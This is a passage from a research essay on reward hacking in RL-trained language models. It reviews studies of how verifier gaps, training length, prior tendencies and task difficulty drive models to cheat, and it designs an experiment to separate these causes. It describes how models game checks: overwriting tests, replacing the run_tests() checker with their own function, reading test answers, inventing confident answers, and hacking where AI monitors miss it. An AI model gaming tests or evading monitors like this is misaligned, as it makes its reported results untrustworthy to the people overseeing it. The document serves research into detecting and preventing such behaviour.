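Other studies make tasks harder by degrees instead of impossible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games with planted ways to cheat. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, Tower of Hanoi by adding disks and the 15-puzzle by shuffling it more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each of the five levels of difficulty. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so individual rates are rough. But the researchers deliberately changed only the difficulty within each game, and the effect appeared even though the models didn't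 have to write software.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built machine-learning models from data that contained tempting shortcuts. They hacked less when larger datasets made a real pattern easier to find. But on a task with no real pattern, the judges counted only 16.3% of submissions as hacks, compared with 57.1% across all tasks. Agents often looked at the test answers on that task, but the judges didn't count this as a hack if the submitted model didn't use those answers and performed no better than chance. The low rate may therefore be due more to how the judges defined a hack than to the agents' restraint.

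Difficulty also mattered in Gui's repository tasks. No model searched for the answer when it only had to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a label to a file format. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between runs, so the tasks that counted as difficult were ones that models could sometimes solve. This suggests that models can cheat even when a task isn't impossible. But difficulty alone doesn't make every model cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same 20 tasks and did nothing that Gui considered clear cheating.

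*Breaking Bad* (2026) looked inside models for a signal that a task was going badly. The signal tended to rise before a model cheated, as we would expect if difficulty builds pressure during a run. But in 73% of runs without cheating, the signal also reached the level at which models cheated in other runs. The researchers conclude that the signal makes cheating more likely but doesn't trigger it at any fixed level.

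Coding tasks used in training are probably harder for the model than ordinary chat requests. Gui explains that a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, so developers have a reason to choose tasks near the limit of its ability. Current models can easily handle many chat requests, such as rewording an email, but chat also includes requests they can't fulfill, such as a question about an obscure fact they never learned. Nobody seems to have measured honest success rates in the two settings on a common scale.

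A chat question that the model can't answer is like an impossible coding task, and inventing an answer is like writing a program to satisfy a faulty test. To separate difficulty from the other causes, researchers would have to match coding tasks and chat requests by how often the model succeeds honestly, and allow it to admit failure in both. If the difference in hack rates disappeared, difficulty would explain most of the pattern. If it remained, coding would be worse for some other reason.

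## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment that varied the verifier, the amount of training and the starting model together, in both coding and chat, could separate the three explanations. None of the studies described so far does this. Zhang's paired runs on weaker and better tests come closest, but they used very small models, short coding tasks and at most 800 training steps.

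### The design

Researchers would train models using either a verifier with known gaps or a repaired version of it, for either a short or a long time. They would start from two base models, one that rarely hacks before reinforcement learning and one that hacks more often. That makes eight combinations, or 16 if they run each one in both coding and chat.

Researchers don't need separate runs for short and long training. They can test a checkpoint saved early in each long run, so eight kinds of run cover all 16 combinations. The learning rate has to stay constant for this to work, because if it falls gradually over 2,000 steps, the model at step 200 isn't comparable to one that has finished a 200-step run.

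Two base models from different developers would differ in much more than their hack rates. A cleaner experiment would start from one model and make the second by adding a few hacks to its fine-tuning data, as Khalifa and colleagues did. This would show whether the starting hack rate matters, but not whether pretraining causes it. To test that, researchers could change the pretraining data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, whose developer has released the whole pipeline and checkpoints from every stage.

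In coding, the leaky verifier could run its tests where the model can overwrite them, and the repaired one could run them where it can't. In chat, the model could answer questions about a long document. The leaky judge would see only the question and the answer, so a confident made-up answer might pass, while the repaired judge would also see the document. The base model should have about the same rate of honest success in both settings, and admitting failure should earn the same reward in both.

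Ideally, all runs would start from a model with no safety training. Safety training may work better in chat than in coding, so the two wouldn't be comparable even if every model received the same training. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for hacking in coding and for following their constitution on chat-style questions, which made up about a quarter of each training step. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models hacked no less in coding than they did without the chat-style questions.

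The repaired verifier should give a failed hack the same score as an honest failure. If it penalized hacks, it would train the model not to hack, which is a different experiment.

### What each explanation predicts

Each trained model then attempts new tasks whose verifiers have gaps, without further training. The table gives the predicted change in each model's hack rate relative to its rate before reinforcement learning, and each row applies to both base models.

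| Training before the test | Only the verifier matters | Only the dose matters | Only the prior matters | Hacking needs a leaky verifier and long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky verifier, short | Rises | Little change | No change | Little change |
| Leaky verifier, long | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Repaired verifier, short | No rise | Little change | No change | No rise |
| **Repaired verifier, long** | **No rise** | **Rises** | **No change** | **No rise** |

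The result in the last row would decide between weak verifiers and the amount of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the leaky test tasks before training and 30% after long training on a repaired verifier. The repaired verifier never rewarded it for hacking, so weak verifiers can't explain the increase.

If only the prior matters, the base model that hacked more at the start should stay ahead by the same amount in every row. The formula that combines all three explanations predicts a large rise in hacking only after long training on the leaky verifier. It also predicts that the model with the higher starting rate will hack more until both rates approach 100%.

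To check for an interaction, researchers would compare the effect of longer training under the two verifiers. For example, longer training might raise the hack rate from 5% to 40% with the leaky verifier and from 4% to 6% with the repaired one, an increase of 35 percentage points compared with 2. If the difference were smaller, whether an interaction appeared could depend on whether researchers compared relative or absolute changes. They should therefore choose the scale in advance, and log odds would match the formula.

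The evaluator-advantage explanation would be wrong if hacking rose as much with the repaired verifier as with the leaky one, and audits confirmed the repair. The pure form of the dose explanation would be wrong if long training on the repaired verifier produced no rise. The weaker claim that more training makes hacking worse would be doubtful if models trained on the leaky verifier hacked as much after short training as after long training. The pretrained-prior explanation would be wrong if two models with very different starting rates ended up hacking equally often, at a rate well below 100%.

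If hack rates in coding and chat were about equal once the verifier, training length, starting hack rate and difficulty were matched, differences in those factors would be enough to explain why models usually misbehave more in coding. If coding were still worse, the likely reason would be something specific to it, such as tools that give the model more ways to cheat.

### Scoring the runs

A check that isn't used in training should score every response. In coding, extra tests aren't enough, since about half of the apparent false positives in Zhang's study were not real bugs. Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge was very good at catching unambiguous hacks and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly.

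AI judges can also bias the comparison if they catch some models' hacks more often than others'. In Khursheed and colleagues' tests on software repositories, AI monitors missed more hacks by the models with a constitution than by the original model, apparently because the models with a constitution hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. People should therefore review a random sample of responses from each combination, without knowing which model wrote them.

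The test tasks should include both familiar and unfamiliar gaps. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. After training, both models hacked more on new tasks, but much less outside software engineering than within it. On unfamiliar tasks, they often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. In a maze task, the model rarely looked for the file containing the flawed reward function, but it exploited the flaw when it noticed it.

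A low hack rate on the test tasks can therefore mean that the model didn't find the gap, even if it was inclined to exploit it. Long training on a repaired verifier could raise the hack rate by making the model better at finding gaps, without making it more inclined to exploit them. To separate ability from inclination, researchers could run each test twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a request to look for hacks, as EleutherAI did.

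Apart from that request, the instructions should be identical throughout. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows how widely instructions can vary. One of its prompts describes hacking as helpful and aligned, while another says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it.

### How many training runs

Suppose the true hack rates in two combinations are 5% and 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each combination needs about

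(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430 attempts.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket adds the variances of a single attempt at each rate, and the denominator is the squared difference between the two rates.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts from one trained model all depend on how its training happened to go. For example, Li and colleagues did ten multiplication runs with the same settings, and the runs ended with very different hacked shares. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

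If ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between runs, then m attempts from one run are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. If hack rates typically differ between runs by about 8 percentage points, ρ is roughly 0.1. In that case, 100 attempts from one run are worth about nine independent ones, and 10,000 are worth just under ten. Matching 430 independent attempts would take about 47 training runs for each combination, with 100 attempts from each. To detect an interaction of the same size, researchers would need about twice as many, because they would be comparing four rates instead of two.

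Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. If hacking took over in one of ten runs under one condition and eight of ten under another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.005. Two of ten against seven of ten would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five pairs of runs, as in Zhang's main comparison, the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/32, or about 0.03, even if every pair differs in the same direction. Ten runs per condition could therefore settle the decisive comparison if long training has a very large effect, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

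### Auditing the verifier during training

A verifier that is sound at the start may not stay sound as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. If the repaired verifier stopped catching some hacks halfway through this experiment, the model would be rewarded for them, and a rise in hacking would no longer be evidence for the dose explanation.

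Researchers would therefore have to re-audit the verifier at each checkpoint, using the current model's own responses and a separate attacker at least as capable as that model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on repository repairs, describes such an attacker. The model's developers ran a "hack agent" on their training environments, closed the gaps it found and repeated this until it found no more.

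An audit before training can miss gaps. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before launch but still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some public training environments leaked the answer. SWE-Gym, for example, exposed the correct fix through the repository's history.

If a model finds a new gap in the verifier, the safest response would be to repair the gap and restart every run that used that verifier. Discarding only the runs in which the model found the gap would be a mistake, because those may be the models most inclined to look for one. Fixing the verifier partway through would mean that the short and long checkpoints had trained on different verifiers. If restarting them all were impractical, researchers could keep all the runs and include the verifier's measured false-positive rate at each checkpoint in their analysis.

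Verifier errors would be harder to avoid in chat. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges against a panel of frontier models. The weak judge they chose wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. A strong judge with the source document might do better, but probably not as well as a sound set of tests. The result of long training on a repaired verifier would therefore be easier to interpret in coding than in chat.

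Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when a full audit is needed that takes less work than the audit itself. They put the checklist in the prompt, sampled answers from the model, and calculated how much less likely the same model would have been to write them without the checklist. This difference shrank as the model learned to follow the checklist. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or grew again midway through training, even as the judge's reward kept rising. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

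### An open testbed

Researchers could already run much of the coding half of the experiment on an open-source testbed based on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(). When the loophole is open, the model can define its own function with that name, which replaces the real one. Researchers can close the loophole without changing the problems or the training method.

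The testbed uses Qwen3-4B, which hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training. When trained with the gap open, it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked about 79% of the time on new problems, even though the tests used different function names. When trained with the gap closed, it had a hack rate of about zero on the same hackable tests.

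This is a small version of the decisive comparison, and its result goes against the pure dose explanation. But 200 steps is short, and one small model with one kind of gap can't show what much heavier training would do. The gap is also very broad, since the same hack works on every problem.

A longer version would be feasible. A 200-step run takes about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, or 12 GPU hours. At that rate, ten runs of 2,000 steps for each of the four pairings of verifier and base model would take about 4,800 GPU hours, less than 5% of the GPU hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The chat half would take more compute because an AI judge has to score every answer.

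Other open resources could fill some of the gaps. EleutherAI's coding problems also come with a secure verifier, so they could supply both the leaky and the repaired conditions. The games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* would help test whether hacking spreads beyond code, and a program can detect their planted hacks.

AISI released coding environments, checkpoints and training settings with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The release includes comparison runs with the hacks disabled. After training on documents about reward hacking, both Olmo 3 models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but both GPT-OSS models did not unless the prompt described the hacks. In another setting, one Olmo run learned to hack and later stopped, so testing only at the end of training would have missed the hacking.

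### What developers could publish

Academic experiments can't match the scale of frontier training, and outsiders can't reconstruct what happened in a frontier run. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that proprietary training recipes make it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimization in these models. Developers could make much of the missing comparison possible by publishing three kinds of figures:

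- **Reinforcement-learning compute by domain**, along with the number of steps and the KL divergence on coding and chat prompts.
- **Audited false-positive rates** for the verifiers in each domain, with a description of the attacker and the number of tasks. Developers could repeat the audit on responses from later checkpoints.
- **Hack rates by checkpoint**, measured on a fixed set of leaky tasks before and after a repair. Developers could report the shares of correct and accepted responses alongside the hacked share, as Moya and colleagues do.

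A developer could also test the explanations by repairing a verifier in the middle of a run. Suppose a checkpoint hacks 9% of the leaky test tasks when the developer discovers a gap in the verifier. The developer could train one copy of the model for another 1,000 steps with the old verifier and a second copy for the same number of steps with the repaired one. If hacking rose to 20% with the old verifier but stayed at 9% with the repaired one, the further rise would have depended on the gap. If both copies reached 20%, training would have increased hacking even after the repair.

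Both copies would have earned rewards for hacks before the repair, so this experiment couldn't show the effect of long training on a verifier that was sound from the start. But it would test a frontier model under realistic conditions, and the repair might not take much work. In Zhang's study, the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives.
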